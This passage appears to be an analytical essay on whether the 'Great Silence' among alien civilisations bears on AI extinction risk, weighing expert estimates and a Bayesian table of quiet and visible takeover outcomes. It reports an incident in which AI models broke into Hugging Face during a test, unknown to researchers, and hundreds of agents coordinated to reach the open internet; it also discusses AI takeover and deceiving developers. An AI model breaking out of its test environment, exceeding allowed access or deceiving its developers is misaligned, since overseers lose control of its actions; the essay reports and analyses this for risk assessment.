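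Garrett uses the silence to argue for urgent regulation of AI. The silence is consistent with the short lifetimes he proposes but does not establish them, so the case for regulation has to rest on what we know about AI itself.

### Direct evidence about AI

We can learn about our own risk by studying the AI that people are building. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers running it knowing. According to a Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr (2026), later details showed that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Such an incident is some evidence about whether developers can control their systems, though it does not show that AI will destroy humanity.

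AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a survey that asked thousands of AI researchers about the chance of extinction or something similarly bad, using four versions of the question. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

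These figures are not estimates of the base rate. Hubinger's covers a single decade and allows that AI might not become capable enough in that time. Someone who gave a 10% chance of extinction within the decade and a 50% chance of sufficiently advanced AI would imply a 20% risk of extinction if such AI arrived.

The figures also lack a firm basis. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% risk within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected, telling Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Her criticism is fair when a prediction doesn't explain how extinction would happen. It applies less to narrower claims that researchers can check, such as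 whether a model will deceive its developers in a given test.

How the silence changes such an estimate depends on further assumptions about AI. The second column below shows one person's estimates for a civilisation that reaches advanced AI, including a 10% chance that AI destroys its makers. The third shows how those estimates would change if that person learned that ten million civilisations had reached advanced AI before us and none had become visible, assuming the relative odds of the quiet outcomes stayed the same.

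| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet takeover | 2% | 9% |
| Visible takeover | 8% | Almost 0 |
| Other destruction | 5% | 23% |
| Quiet survival | 15% | 68% |
| Visible survival | 70% | Almost 0 |

The chance of any visible outcome falls from 78% to almost nothing, but the chance that AI destroys its makers falls only from 10% to 9%. If the person had thought that most takeovers were quiet (8% quiet and 2% visible), that chance would have risen to 29%. In general, the silence raises the estimate only if takeovers are more likely to be quiet than outcomes as a whole, which we can't judge without knowing how AI would behave. If there were never any other civilisations, the estimate should stay at 10%.

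Direct evidence should therefore carry much more weight. If takeovers and survival are both quiet, an empty sky is equally likely whether AI destroys 10% of its makers or 90%, so it cannot shift the odds between them. An experimental result twice as likely under the 90% figure would double the odds in favour of that figure. Armstrong notes that 20 bits of information are enough to overcome odds of a million to one. Twenty independent results of that strength would provide 20 bits.

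The expert estimates also make AI a poor explanation for the silence, if they apply to other species at all. If AI destroyed 10% of civilisations, nine million out of ten million would survive it, and something else would have to destroy them or keep them quiet. One can consistently believe that AI poses a serious risk to humanity and that it has never destroyed another civilisation.
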